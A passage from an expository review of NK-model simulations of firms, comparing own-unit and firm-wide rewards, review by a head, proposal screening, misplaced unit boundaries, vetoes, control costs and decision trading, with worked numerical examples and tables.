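A head who reviews proposals ends the loops, because the head accepts only changes that raise the firm's performance. There are only 64 possible sets of choices, so the changes must eventually stop. The head can also approve two changes together that neither manager would have made alone. When each proposal would help the firm alone but the two are incompatible, as often happens under firm-wide rewards, the head can approve only the better one.

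The same reward therefore has opposite effects on how widely a firm searches. In a firm without review, a department makes any change that raises its own reward. Own-unit managers will make some changes that lower the firm's performance, and firm-wide managers refuse them. Switching to firm-wide rewards takes those moves away, so the firm has more places to get stuck. At K = 5 the average number of sticking points rises from 1 to about 4.3. (Under own-unit rewards, each manager is content with a given set of choices with a probability of 1/8, which makes 64 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1.)

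With review, a change needs the approval of both the manager and the head. Managers with own-unit rewards are willing to propose changes that hurt the firm, but the head rejects them. These managers also won't propose changes that hurt their own department, even if they would help the firm, and the head can't approve a change that nobody has proposed. Firm-wide rewards remove that obstacle and let more changes through, as with A's option 011 in the example.

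The 2003 article describes this as a balance between search and stability. A firm has to search widely enough to find a good set of choices, and then stop. Anything that widens the search usually makes a separate source of stability more valuable, so the value of a reward depends on who reviews the decisions. In the model, a firm that replaced departmental bonuses with company-wide ones and at the same time dismissed its coordinating managers, on the grounds that everyone now shared a goal, would fall from .896 to about .72.

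The article also identifies circumstances in which a hierarchy leads to worse long-run performance. Rivkin and Siggelkow later call the head an important source of inertia, because the head keeps the current choices whenever the alternatives on offer would lower performance. In Case 1, the firm had to pass through a bad state to reach the best one, so a head who saw only one unit's proposal at a time would have kept the firm from getting there.

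### More able managers

In the simulations, a firm may not benefit when its managers consider more options, and the reason depends on whether there is a review.

Without review, two managers who each weigh all seven alternatives nearly always both find an improvement, and their changes conflict. Less able managers often miss improvements. If each considers only one alternative, drawn at random, then in some periods one manager finds an improvement and the other doesn't, and the manufacturer in the example gets both the custom goods and the high price. Missed opportunities therefore have the same effect as the coin toss in Case 3. Under firm-wide rewards, able managers particularly need a head, contrary to the usual view that capable people can be left alone.

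When a head reviews proposals and managers are rewarded for their own unit's results, more capable managers can make the firm perform worse. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) simulated firms with eight decisions, two departments and a reviewing head. Each manager could weigh between one and four single-decision changes per period and had to send the head two proposals. Performance declined significantly as managers weighed more changes. Firms whose managers weighed only one change had fewer sticking points and tried about twice as many different sets of choices over 200 periods as those whose managers weighed all four.

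This happens because managers screen out options before the head sees them. Suppose that two of a department's four possible changes would help the department and two would hurt it. A manager who sees all four sends up the two that help every period, so the head never hears of the others, even if one of them would be excellent for the firm. A manager who sees only one change per period can send only that change and the current settings, so the head eventually hears about all four. The result held when managers could consider larger changes, when the head could weigh more options, and when managers could send up more proposals. It disappeared only when decisions were not coupled across departments or when managers had to report every alternative they examined.

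Rivkin and Siggelkow compare this with an American industrial computing firm. Its senior managers had encouraged departments to explore more widely but rejected many of the ideas because they did not fit the company's direction. When the managers made departments cut their lists of innovative projects by 33%, the rate of new product introductions rose by 150%. One would expect this pattern from the simulation. But a department with fewer projects also has more money and staff for each, which could have produced the same rise without any change in what managers concealed.

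Andersen Worldwide is a closer example of the mechanism. In the 1980s and 1990s, the firm tried to get its audit partners to refer clients to its consulting arm. The auditors feared for their reputations with clients and wanted to book consulting revenue in their own division. They kept leads to themselves even when a referral would have been profitable for the firm, which left its leaders with no referral to overrule.

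Firm-wide rewards largely remove the motive for screening. A manager who ranks proposals by their value to the firm will send up those the head would want to see, so the list improves when the manager sees more options. The manager may still misjudge a proposal that is valuable only if the other department also changes, because the manager ranks proposals as if the other department will stay the same.

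### How the results depend on the assumptions

The managers in the model never tire or shirk. If firm-wide pay also weakens effort, as the economic theory of teams predicts, a drop in performance of just under 4% would erase the lead that firm-wide rewards have in reviewed firms, reducing .93 to .896, the level under own-unit rewards. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) discuss firm-wide incentives as a remedy for screening, but acknowledge that such incentives dull the incentives within each department and that managers need costly expertise and information before they can take couplings into account. Andersen tried and failed to find a scheme that would make auditors and consultants work well in their own fields and also refer clients to each other, and the two businesses eventually separated. Accounting for weaker effort would not help firm-wide rewards in unreviewed firms, where they already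 perform worse than own-unit rewards.

The ranking of unreviewed firms depends much more on the assumption that the managers don't talk. In most companies, two managers who share a goal and keep undoing each other's work would notice after a round or two and agree on who should move first. Under firm-wide rewards, neither would have a reason to mislead the other. If they took turns, every change would raise the firm's performance, so loops could not occur. A rough calculation for K = 5 puts such firms above .9, against about .87 for own-unit managers who take turns, so firm-wide rewards would be better even without a head. The .72 figure is therefore most relevant to units that commit at the same time and can't easily consult each other, such as divisions that each base their annual budget on the others' figures from last year.

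The simulated managers also know exactly what each alternative would contribute if nothing else changed, and the head knows exactly what each combination is worth. Real results are noisier. *Cautious Exploitation*, a study of search under uncertain feedback, points out that even a very effective way of organizing product development will sometimes produce a disappointing product. A firm must therefore be able to stick with a good choice as well as find one. Noise weakens the head's guarantee that performance never falls, since a head who misreads the results can approve a harmful change or abandon a good one. It probably also makes firm-wide rewards harder to act on than own-unit rewards, because managers have to judge effects in departments they don't run. The 2003 figures can't show how large either effect is.

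The head in the model wants only the best for the firm and compares proposals at no cost. Real heads can fall short of this, and one of Rivkin and Siggelkow's examples is the hard-drive maker Seagate. Its engineers proposed developing the new 3.5-inch drive. The marketing organization, which preferred high-margin products for existing customers, sent top executives extensive evidence that the market was small. The executives stayed with the existing technology, and Seagate's market position later declined severely. They may have wanted what was best for the firm, but they had to judge it from information selected by a department with a stake in the decision.

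Whirlpool, the appliance maker, had trouble handling the number of proposals it received. In 1999 its Executive Committee invited innovation from everyone, and regional teams proposed exercise equipment, a household maid service and modular tailgating equipment. By 2001 the committee had to tie new projects to the company's existing brands. In the simulation, requiring managers to send up every option they considered would eliminate screening, but Whirlpool had 68,000 employees and a committee of nine. Limiting projects to existing brands made the committee's work manageable, but it ruled out some options before anyone had assessed them and relied on top management to know where the good ones were likely to be.

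## Simulated firms: fast improvement against good final results

Long-run figures do not measure how quickly a firm improves. A retailer whose customers change their habits every year may never reach the long run, so it could prefer a design that improves quickly even if it eventually stops at a worse set of choices. *Balancing Search and Stability* also reports performance at periods 4 and 100. Under own-unit rewards, the design that leads at period 4 can trail at period 100.

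### Period 4 and period 100

The firm again makes six fully coupled decisions (K = 5), three in each department, and both managers have own-unit rewards. The reviewing head receives one proposal from each manager.

| Role of the head | Period 4 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | .780 | .882 |
| Reviews one proposal per manager | .828 | .865 |

Random choice would score .65. By period 4, the reviewed firm has made more than four-fifths of the improvement on that score that it will make by period 100, while the unreviewed firm has made little more than half of its own. Unreviewed firms whose managers weigh all seven alternatives averaged only .810 in the long run, so the managers here must be less able than those.

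The head's early advantage comes from blocking harmful changes. Suppose both departments contribute .60 and A's manager finds a change that would raise A's contribution to .70. At K = 5 the change also replaces B's contribution with a new random number, which averages .50, so on average the firm gains nothing. Without review, A makes the change even if B falls to .30. A reviewing head considering only this change allows it only if B's new contribution is above .50.

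But review by the head also ends the search sooner. Without review, the firm settles only at a very good set of choices, and on about a third of landscapes it never settles because no set satisfies both departments. With review, the firm stops as soon as the managers have nothing to propose that the head would accept, which can happen at a mediocre set of choices.

When each manager sends two proposals, the reviewed firm reaches .938 by period 100 and beats both firms in the table. In the 2006 version of the model, keeping the current settings counts as a proposal, so a manager who sends only one can propose no change whenever nothing would help the department. Requiring two proposals forces the manager to include at least one real change, even an unwelcome one, so the head hears of more options that would hurt the department but help the firm.

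The second proposal adds .073, about twice what firm-wide rewards added in reviewed firms with fully able managers. Both bring hidden options to the head, so a firm that adopted both would probably gain less than the two gains combined.

At K = 0, where the head has nothing to correct, review only slows the firm down.

### How the reward affects speed

These figures are all for own-unit rewards. A rough calculation shows how firm-wide rewards would affect speed if each manager weighed all seven alternatives and sent the head one proposal. At K = 5, the performance of every set of choices is an independent random draw. Under firm-wide rewards, each manager proposes the best of seven new sets, and the head compares the two proposals with the current set and with the set that combines both changes. The head therefore gets the best of 16 draws, which averages about .92 of the maximum after one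 period. Under own-unit rewards, each manager's proposal is the best for one department but random for the other, and the head's choice averages about .88.

Without review, both managers usually move at the same time, and the firm ends up with an effectively random set of decisions under either reward. The table compares these estimates with the long-run results of the 2003 simulation.

| Design | After one period (calculated) | Long run (simulated) |
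|---|---|---|
| Own-unit reward, no review | .69 | .810 |
| Firm-wide reward, no review | .70 | about .72 |
| Own-unit reward, review | .88 | .896 |
| Firm-wide reward, review | .92 | about .93 |

With review, firms improve faster and end up performing better under firm-wide rewards than under own-unit rewards. Without review, firms perform almost equally well at first under either reward, but those with firm-wide rewards then improve very little, while those with own-unit rewards keep improving. Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo also found that own-unit rewards bring slow gains, in firms where the boundaries between departments are in the wrong places.

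The first-period advantage of firm-wide rewards depends on the assumption that managers know immediately how a change will affect the other department. If they needed several periods to find out, managers rewarded for their own unit's results could act sooner, and own-unit rewards could have the early advantage instead.

### Turbulence and complexity

The value of speed depends on how often the firm has to restart its search. In *Speed and Search*, Siggelkow and Rivkin (2005) simulated firms with several departments and different formal designs, and controlled the turbulence and complexity of the firms' surroundings. In NK models, complexity usually means more coupling, and turbulence usually means that the contributions change while the firm is still searching. According to the article, firms have to improve quickly in turbulent settings, search broadly in complex ones, and balance the two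 in settings that are both. Siggelkow and Rivkin identify designs that cope well with each of the three settings, and relate their results to equifinality, the idea that quite different designs can perform equally well.

The period 4 and period 100 figures give a rough sense of this trade-off. A fully coupled firm with own-unit rewards and one proposal per manager would do better with review if its contributions were redrawn every four periods, but better without it if they stayed the same for a hundred. The simulated firms can't change how strongly their decisions are coupled, whereas Rantakari's firm responds to a volatile market by loosening the links between its divisions and tying pay to divisional results.

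The abstract of *Speed and Search* emphasizes the powers of department heads, who may be able to withhold information about their options, control the agenda, veto proposals for the whole firm or act without permission. It does not say which reward leads to faster improvement or broader search. Siggelkow and Rivkin find that, depending on which of those powers department heads have, giving them ample capacity to process information can slow the firm's improvement as well as narrow its search. The slowdown probably occurs because department heads who examine more options can fill their lists with changes that suit their own departments. If the head of the firm rejects all of these changes, the firm does not improve in that period.

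Firm-wide rewards should help most in firms whose department heads can block decisions, and least in firms whose department heads can act alone. A manager with a firm-wide reward has little reason to hide a good option, keep it off the agenda or veto it, but two such managers can still act at the same moment and spoil each other's changes.

### More search by departments, less by the firm

*When exploration backfires* (Siggelkow and Rivkin, 2006) shows that more exploration by a firm's junior members can make the firm as a whole explore less widely when couplings cross departments and managers screen their proposals. When no couplings cross departments, more exploration by managers can improve performance.

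In the fully coupled firm with eight decisions and a reviewing head, a manager who can weigh only one change per period has no choice about what to send up, so the reward has no effect. Over time the head sees each department's four possible changes, alone and in all 16 combinations with the other department's. The firm gets stuck only at a set of choices that beats all 24 alternatives. Each of the 256 possible sets has a 1/25 probability of doing this, so the average landscape has 256/25, or about ten, sticking points.

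When managers can weigh several changes, their reward determines which ones they leave out. Under own-unit rewards, the number of sticking points rises with every additional change they can weigh. Rivkin and Siggelkow note that performance can still be highest at an intermediate level of exploration, because managers who see more options also make better use of good opportunities. In their model, performance always declines when exploration becomes very high.

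### Own-unit rewards first, firm-wide rewards later

A firm can also change its design partway through the search. Rivkin and Siggelkow compare three firms over 200 periods, each with eight fully coupled decisions. In the integrated firm, one department makes all the decisions and accepts only changes that improve the whole firm. In the decentralized firm, two departments with four decisions each pursue their own results, and no head reviews their choices. The third firm is decentralized for 50 periods and then becomes integrated.

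The integrated firm leads the decentralized one early, but the decentralized firm later overtakes it. A firm that switches from decentralized to integrated finishes ahead of both. Before the switch, its departments find a promising region of the landscape by making changes that an integrated firm would reject. After the switch, the firm makes the remaining improvements and settles. The result does not depend on switching at exactly period 50.

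Counting the sticking points shows how much of this is due to the reward. The integrated firm can stop at any local peak, and there are about 28. The decentralized firm stops only where neither department can improve its own results by changing one of its four decisions. Each department has a 1/5 probability of being satisfied with a given set of choices, so there are 256 × 1/5 × 1/5, or about ten, sticking points. With firm-wide rewards, the two departments could stop at the same peaks as the integrated firm, so the difference in the number of sticking points comes entirely from the reward. The division into departments still matters, because two departments can move at once.

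Rivkin and Siggelkow therefore advise firms that need a major change, and can tolerate a period of broad search, to let units pursue their own interests at first and later hold them accountable for their effect on the whole firm. Schwab's separation and later reabsorption of e.schwab fits this advice.

The advice does not apply to every firm. If decisions are not coupled, the decentralized firm improves faster because its departments work in parallel, but all three firms eventually reach the best set of choices. Firms that start close to the best set do better if they stay integrated throughout, because a period of decentralization can lead them away from it. Rivkin and Siggelkow suggest that this was true of Vanguard, a mutual fund company that adopted the internet without creating a separate e-commerce division. Vanguard already sold directly to customers and sent them information by mail,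 so it had less to change than Schwab. The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured how far either company was from its best set of choices, and comparing two successful companies can't show that either would have done worse with the other's design.

A reorganization can help even when the new structure is no better than the old one. Sets of choices that are sticking points under two different structures tend to perform much better than those that are sticking points under only one. A firm that changes its structure will therefore tend to leave a poor sticking point but stay at a good one. The same reasoning should apply to rewards, since they also determine where a firm gets stuck. If a company's results improve after it replaces departmental bonuses with company-wide ones, the change itself may be the cause, and the company might have done worse with company-wide bonuses from the start.

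Some conflict between departments can help even when the firm could have avoided it. Rivkin and Siggelkow simulated a problem with two groups of four decisions, coupled within each group but not between them. If each department holds one group, the firm is divided correctly and the choice of reward makes no difference. But each department has an average of 16/5, or 3.2, local peaks and can settle early on a poor one. The firm performed better when each department held two decisions from each group and a head reviewed the departments' proposals. Each department's changes altered the other's situation and forced the other to keep searching. Without a head, the mixed departments performed worst of all the designs tested, while adding a head to the correctly divided firm made no difference. Rivkin and Siggelkow see the combination of mixed departments and a head at Toyota, which keeps functional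 departments such as styling and manufacturing and relies on chief engineers to coordinate them.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that firms may benefit from gradually becoming less willing to accept temporary losses, as in annealing, a mathematical search method that allows many harmful steps early on and fewer later. A firm could do this by starting with an incentive weight near 0 and raising it towards 1, but their simulation includes only an abrupt change of structure.

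Real managers, unlike the simulated ones, might anticipate such a change. The head of a unit that will soon lose its separate accounts may avoid risky projects that would pay off only after the merger, or rush through choices that will be hard to reverse. Whirlpool's executives faced a related problem when they limited innovation to existing brands. They rewarded managers who had explored more widely before the limit existed, so that other managers would expect rewards for innovating within it.

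## Simulated firms whose departments are drawn in the wrong places

A firm rarely knows exactly which of its decisions are coupled. It divides them among units by habit, profession or its managers' best guess, so some couplings will probably cross unit boundaries. Rewards might help in two opposite ways. The firm could reward every unit for the performance of the whole, so that each takes account of the harm it does to others. Or it could reward each unit only for its own performance, accept that units will disrupt one another, and hope that the disruption pushes them towards better choices. Dosi and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated firms whose true couplings they knew.

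The simulated firm makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in four true blocks of five. Each decision is coupled only to the other four in its block, so a firm with one unit per block has the correct decomposition. The researchers also simulated firms with wrong decompositions. In the finest, each of 20 units holds a single decision. In another, which the researchers call almost right, five units hold four decisions each, so the unit with decisions 5 to 8 has one decision from the first true block and three from the second.

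In each period, one randomly chosen unit considers a change, and the firm keeps the change if it raises the relevant reward. There are two own-unit rewards. The individual reward depends on the contribution of the decision that changes, and the block reward depends on the average contribution of the unit's own decisions. The firm-wide reward depends on the contributions of all 20 decisions. The simulation covers 200 firms, each with newly drawn contributions, over 1,000 periods.

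Only one unit moves at a time, unlike in Rivkin and Siggelkow's two-department firm, so firms with firm-wide rewards cannot fall into loops.

### One proposal under three rewards

The six-decision example from the first section shows how the three rewards differ. The true blocks are still decisions 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, but this time the firm assigns decisions 1 and 2 to one unit and 3 to 6 to another. The proposal is again to switch decisions 1 and 2 together, from 000000 to 110000.

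| Reward | Before | After | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, decision 1 | .29 | .55 | accept |
| Individual, decision 2 | .73 | .64 | refuse |
| Block, decisions 1 and 2 | .510 | .595 | accept |
| Firm-wide | .638 | .655 | accept |

Block and firm-wide rewards both lead to 110000. Individual rewards lead to 100000, which lowers the firm's performance to .515. (Dosi and colleagues print .667 for 110000, but the contributions in their own table average .655. The firm accepts the change with either figure.)

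Block and firm-wide rewards lead to different choices at the next step. Switching decision 3 as well would raise performance from .655 to .680, the highest that any combination of the six decisions can reach. The unit that holds decision 3 makes the switch under a firm-wide reward but not under a block reward, because that decision's contribution would fall from .57 to .39 while the gains went to decisions 1 and 2.

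With individual rewards, this firm never settles on one set of decisions. The next table keeps decisions 4 to 6 at 0 and shows which managers would gain by switching only their own decision.

| Decisions 1 to 3 | Firm's performance | Managers who would switch |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | .638 | 1 |
| 100 | .515 | 2 and 3 |
| 010 | .563 | 2 and 3 |
| 001 | .665 | 3 |
| 110 | .655 | 1 |
| 101 | .582 | 1 and 2 |
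| 011 | .675 | 1 and 2 |
| 111 | .680 | 3 |

In each of the eight settings, including the best, at least one manager wants to change a decision. A firm that reaches 111000 moves away from it as soon as decision 3's manager gets a turn. With firm-wide rewards, the firm would reach 111000 from any of these settings and stay there.

### Performance over 1,000 periods

Narrow rewards look better than this example suggests when results are averaged over many landscapes. Firms with firm-wide rewards improved quickly and had stopped improving by period 100. Firms with narrower rewards sometimes moved to worse sets of choices, but they improved on average and eventually reached a similar level. Those with 20 single-decision units were still improving slightly after 1,000 periods.

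Probability theory explains why the levels are similar. Each true block has 32 settings, of which 32/6, or about 5.3, are local peaks. The whole firm therefore has about 800 peaks, and under firm-wide rewards it stops at the first one it reaches. Performance at a peak averages about .66. Under individual rewards, a block settles only where all five managers are content. Each block has one such setting on average, and each manager there has the better of two random contributions, which averages .67. Individual rewards therefore lead to a longer search but a result hardly better than an average peak.

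About a third of blocks have no setting that satisfies all five managers. Roughly four in five firms contain at least one such block, so they never stop changing. The slight rise late in the simulation probably comes from blocks that do have such a setting but take a long time to reach it.

With the correct decomposition, block and firm-wide rewards lead to the same changes, and both do better than individual rewards. Dosi and colleagues conclude that conflict between units can substitute for an accurate division of the problem, which is a generous reading of this experiment. To isolate the effect of rewards, they let units change only one decision at a time, however many they held. Under firm-wide rewards, a badly divided firm then does practically as well as a correctly divided one. Narrow rewards only matched, after hundreds of periods, what firm-wide rewards had achieved by period 100.

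### What a common reward cannot repair

Under firm-wide rewards, unit boundaries matter once a unit can change several of its decisions together. A unit that holds a whole true block can try all 32 settings and keep the best, which averages about .76. Five units with one decision each stop at a local peak, as the two units do in Case 1, because none of them can propose changing more than one decision, however much they care about the firm.

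Marengo and Dosi (2005) studied this limit in a model without any conflict of interest. In the model, as Dosi, Faillo and colleagues describe it in *Toward Formal Representations of Search Processes and Routines in Organizational Problem Solving*, the firm accepts a change only if it improves the firm's overall performance, and each change must fall within one unit. A set of choices is *reachable* if a series of such changes leads to it. When coupled decisions sit in different units, the best set can be unreachable from many starting points. An undivided firm could reach it from any starting point, but with 20 decisions it might have to examine more than a million combinations, while four correctly drawn units would have to examine only 32 each.

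Aligned rewards therefore do not correct a wrong decomposition. The original paper on the 20-decision experiment reports that firm-wide rewards lead to a local optimum when the firm has misunderstood the problem. The same survey appears to contradict this because it summarizes the result as a global optimum. With about 800 peaks per firm, a search that changes one decision at a time would rarely end at the highest one.

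The claim depends on how proposals arise. If the people who make decisions 1 and 2 can meet and propose a joint switch, the boundary between them no longer limits the search. A firm-wide reward would help them agree, since neither would refuse a change that improved the whole firm, but their discussion rather than the reward makes the joint switch an option.

### Vetoes

Narrow rewards keep a badly divided firm searching, but they also lead it to abandon good choices. Dosi and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting one unit veto any change elsewhere that would lower its own reward. In their simulation, decisions still depended on one another in blocks of five, but the firm was divided into ten units of two decisions each. The veto made performance more stable and helped firms with narrow rewards keep good sets of choices. A veto has no effect under firm-wide rewards, because all units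 gain or lose from the same changes.

The effect was stronger in a simpler world, where the true blocks were pairs and each unit held one decision. Dosi and colleagues report that narrow rewards combined with a veto could even outperform firm-wide rewards in that world. They suggest that a veto works well only if the firm has divided its decisions more finely than the true couplings require and the true problem is not too complex.

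The six-decision example shows that a veto can preserve bad choices as well as good ones. Suppose decisions 4 to 6 stay at 0, each manager has an individual reward, and decision 1's manager holds the veto. From 000000 the firm moves to 100000, then to 110000, and then to 010000, where decision 1 contributes .74. The managers of decisions 2 and 3 both want to switch, but decision 1's manager vetoes either change because it would lower that contribution. The firm's performance therefore stays at .563, below where it started. If the firm had started at 111000, the same veto would have kept performance at .680, because decision 3's switch would cut decision 1's contribution from .85 to .55.

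A single veto also seems unlikely to produce the result for the simpler world. Each pair is independent there, so one can calculate the long-run averages exactly.

| Design | Average performance |
|---|---|
| Firm-wide rewards | .687 |
| Individual rewards, no veto | .646 |
| Individual rewards, one veto holder in every pair | .637 |

Only a unit's partner can hurt it, so one veto can stabilize only one of the ten pairs. Even if that pair then contributed the maximum of 1, the firm would average about .681, still less than under firm-wide rewards. Giving one unit in every pair a veto produces slightly worse results than having no vetoes, because the veto holders block more good changes than bad ones. The advantage Dosi and colleagues report must therefore come from some feature of the simulation beyond the veto rule they describe, and it is weak evidence for pairing narrow rewards with vetoes.

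Other models support the more modest claim that vetoes stop cycling. Mihm, Loch and colleagues (2010) analysed firms in which each person works on one part of a coupled problem. Dosi and colleagues report that if people give the rest of the firm less weight than their own part, the search almost certainly becomes unstable as the number of parts grows. Letting managers veto decisions makes the search settle, but on a worse solution.

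How much a veto hurts performance also depends on who holds it and how often they use it. *The formalization of organizational capabilities and learning* (Dosi, Faillo and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which a manager and several agents each rank the possible sets of choices differently, and none of the rankings need match the true one. The manager can veto the agents' decisions or impose others. As the manager intervenes more forcefully, performance first rises, because the agents stop undoing one another's work, and then falls, because the firm ends up with whatever the manager prefers. Full control is best only if the manager already knows the true ranking.

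### Needless overlap and a reviewing head

*Balancing Search and Stability* includes an experiment in which Rivkin and Siggelkow made a firm's departments overlap needlessly, although they could have divided its decisions so that no coupling crossed between departments. The overlap combined with a reviewing head gave the best result. Without review, 22.1% of firms with the same overlap never settled. Similarly, in the eight-decision version described in the previous section, mixed departments did best with a head and worst without one.

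This is better evidence than the veto experiment that disruption can be useful. The overlap keeps both departments searching, as in the eight-decision version, and the head prevents their changes from lowering the firm's performance, whereas a unit with a veto protects only its own performance.

But a head needs alternatives to choose from. In the six-decision example with individual rewards, only the managers of decisions 1 and 6 want to leave 000000, and their switches would lower performance from .638 to .515 and .522. A head who saw no other proposals would reject both, and the firm would stay at 000000. The eight-decision version gives the head more options by requiring each manager to send up two proposals.

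The overlap experiment shows that conflict created by misplaced boundaries can improve a search. But the experiment also changes where decisions are made and who reviews them, so it does not establish that a firm with misplaced boundaries should reward its units narrowly. Earlier sections showed that a reviewing head usually gets better proposals from managers whose reward depends on the whole firm.

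Conflicting rewards can therefore sometimes compensate for a wrong decomposition, but this claim is much less robust than the claim that aligned rewards cannot repair one. It depends on a long search and on something that stops the firm from discarding what it finds. It also depends on how units take turns, because destructive loops no longer put firm-wide rewards at a disadvantage when only one unit moves at a time.

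### The cost of control

Up to this point, units have carried out any change that their reward favours. Dosi and colleagues then added an owner who must pay to get people to act. Keeping a unit at its usual work costs more the more decisions it holds, and changing its work costs more the more decisions change:

profit = performance − c × (decisions in the unit)² − c × (decisions changed)²

The owner accepts a change only if it raises profit. With c = .01, firms with the correct decomposition had lower performance and profit than firms with smaller units. Large units that grouped the wrong decisions together could do extremely badly.

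Profit is lower because larger units cost more to keep at work. A unit of five decisions costs .25, a unit of four costs .16, and a unit of one costs .01, while performance can never exceed 1. The lower performance is more surprising, since a correctly drawn unit can find combinations that smaller units miss. The reason is that the owner has to pay for them. Changing three decisions costs .09, and because a true block makes up only a quarter of the firm, the block's average contribution would have to rise by .36 to cover that. Changing all five costs .25, which would be covered only if every contribution in the block rose from 0 to 1. The owner therefore rejects nearly all of the joint changes that make a correct decomposition valuable.

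This result depends heavily on c. At a tenth of the cost, a three-decision change would be worthwhile if the block's average rose by .036, and correctly drawn units could use most of their advantage. The owner also seems to weigh the whole cost of a change against one period's gain, although the gain would last as long as the firm kept the new choices. A more patient owner would approve more changes.

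Dosi and colleagues also compared people who need control with people they call "angels", who cooperate without it. Angels did best when they understood the problem. But angels in units of the right size that contained the wrong decisions could do worse than people who needed control and worked in pairs. The two groups' units also differed in size, and large, wrongly drawn units performed badly in the other simulations too, so this result doesn't show that costly control improves performance.

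### Redrawing the boundaries

A firm that knows its boundaries are wrong could move them instead of adjusting its rewards. Simulations differ on whether it is safer to make units too small or too large. Dosi and colleagues' control costs favour units that are too small. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), as described in the earlier survey by Dosi and colleagues, left out control costs and found that units that are too large usually do less harm in the long run. When firms improved their units in small steps, performance fell further if the design separated coupled decisions than if it grouped unrelated ones. Smaller units had the advantage only when firms recombined whole units without adjusting the decisions inside them. A firm's best guess therefore depends on whether supervising a large unit harms it more than missing a combination that crosses a boundary.

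Even a correct decomposition can stop a manager from learning. In a model by Marengo and Pasquali (2012), the manager learns by comparing the results of different sets of choices. Giving all coupled decisions to the same person means the manager has to intervene less often. But the firm can then settle on only one set of choices, so the manager has nothing to compare it with, as the 2017 survey by Dosi and colleagues explains. This matters only if the manager's initial view of the problem is wrong.

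Another simulation by Ethiraj and Levinthal tests whether managers can discover the right boundaries by trial and error. The managers can split or merge departments and move decisions between them while the departments continue to search. They always found the true structure when influence between departments ran in only one direction, but never reached a stable division when departments affected each other. Wrong boundaries are thus most likely to last in firms whose departments can undo one another's work, which are also the firms where the choice of reward matters most.

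## Simulated firms with mixed rewards

Most of the simulations described so far compare own-unit rewards with firm-wide ones, the two extremes of the incentive weight w. A weight in between can do better than either. In the two-unit examples from the first section, any weight between .4 and .6 works in both Case 1 and Case 2. It would also let the Case 2 firm recover after reaching (1,1). A unit that switches back loses .2 and gains .5 for the other unit, which raises its own reward if w is above .4.

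Both limits are ratios. If a change raises a unit's own performance by g and lowers that of the others by h, the unit makes it when the weight w is below g/h. One weight can work for both firms only if this ratio is higher for the harmful step that leads to later improvement than for the one that doesn't. Contributions in an NK landscape are random, so the ratios may not be in that order.

### Averages over many landscapes

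In the previous section, firms made up of independent pairs of decisions averaged .646 under own-unit rewards and .687 under firm-wide rewards. An approximate calculation on the same assumptions gives about .67 for w = .25 and .68 for w = .5, so average performance rises with the weight up to w = 1. Firms like the one in Case 1 are too rare to make a mixture best on average.

The mixture loses little, though, because the first increases in w do most of the work. For two units of equal size whose contributions vary independently, the correlation between a unit's reward and the firm's performance is

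(1 + w) / √(2(1 + w²))

This is .71 at w = 0, .95 at w = .5 and 1 at w = 1. In Rivkin and Siggelkow's six-decision firm with a reviewing head, a weight of one-half would improve managers' proposals roughly four-fifths as much as fully firm-wide rewards do.

These estimates do not cover firms whose departments decide at the same time without review. Those firms did better under own-unit rewards, so their best weight is probably well below 1. In the other firms, a mixture is best only if a high weight has some drawback that the basic model leaves out, such as weaker effort or unreliable figures.

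### Errors in measuring results

Suppose a manager has figures for how a change would affect both units, and each figure contains a random error. Counting the other unit's figure brings in real information about the firm, but it also brings in the error. If effects and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the manager makes the best choices for the firm with

w = reliability of the other unit's figure / reliability of the own unit's figure

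where reliability is the share of a figure's variance that comes from real effects. The table shows the best weight when the errors in the two figures are equally large.

| Typical effect on the other unit | No error | Error half the size of the own-unit effect | Error as large as the own-unit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 0 | 0 |
| Half the own-unit effect | 1 | .63 | .40 |
| Equal to the own-unit effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

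If no coupling crosses the boundary, the other unit's figure is just noise, and the best weight on it is 0. With partial coupling, the best weight is between 0 and 1 and falls as the errors grow. With full coupling, it stays at 1 unless the manager judges the other unit less accurately than their own. If the other unit's figure had twice the error variance shown in the last column, the best weight would be .67.

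The rule assumes that managers take the figures at face value, as simulated managers usually do. A manager with a firm-wide reward who knew how reliable each figure was would discount the less reliable one, so the firm would not need to lower the weight.

Friederike Wall's *Emergence of Task Formation in Organizations* (2018) includes errors of this kind in a simulated firm with twelve decisions. The errors in judging new options have a standard deviation of .1 for units and .15 for headquarters, which knows less about each specialty. Headquarters intervenes in only one of the three ways of coordinating that the model compares. Every unit is rewarded for its own results, so the model does not test the weight, but the error levels are a reason to doubt that headquarters can fully correct narrow rewards by reviewing decisions. Blanco-Fernández credits Wall's 2016 work with showing that the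 benefit of firm-wide rewards depends on the couplings between departments, which agrees with the table.

### Units that trade decisions

Stephan Leitner's simulations vary the relative weight of firm-wide and unit-level rewards in firms whose units can also reallocate decisions among themselves. Leitner (2021), in *On the Role of Incentives in Evolutionary Approaches to Organizational Design*, simulated firms with fifteen decisions and five units, each starting with three randomly assigned decisions. In most periods, every unit considers changing one of its decisions, assuming that the other units will change nothing. Every 25 periods, the units can auction responsibility for decisions to one another.

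The units trade decisions in one of two ways. Short-sighted units offer the decision that currently contributes least, and the others bid what they expect it to contribute. Far-sighted units try to bring coupled decisions together, so they offer the decision that seems least coupled to the rest of their own and bid according to how strongly they believe a decision is coupled to those they already hold. Leitner compares both with a firm whose division of decisions among units is fixed from the start and leaves as few couplings between units as possible.

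The reward is α times the average contribution of the unit's own decisions plus 1 − α times the average of everyone else's. Because a unit starts with three decisions and the others have twelve, the incentive weight is (1 − α)/(4α). Leitner plots performance over 500 periods and describes these rankings:

| Reward | α | Starting w | Result of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | 1 | 0 | Worse than the fixed division |
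| Balanced | .5 | .25 | About equal to it |
| Altruistic | .25 | .75 | Far-sighted units equal it, short-sighted units exceed it |

Under individualistic rewards, short-sighted trading did worst when each decision depended on five others. When decisions were in separate blocks of three, so that each depended on only two others, the two ways of trading did equally badly.

In that second setting, no coupling crosses a boundary in the fixed division, so the weight cannot affect the units' choices. The weight affects the trading firms because their boundaries separate coupled decisions. As in Dosi and colleagues' experiment, a reward that reflects the whole firm makes up for badly placed boundaries when units change only one decision at a time. Even the balanced reward largely does so. Over randomly chosen sets of decisions, the correlation between a unit's reward and firm performance is .45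 under the individualistic scheme, .80 under the balanced one and .99 under the altruistic one.

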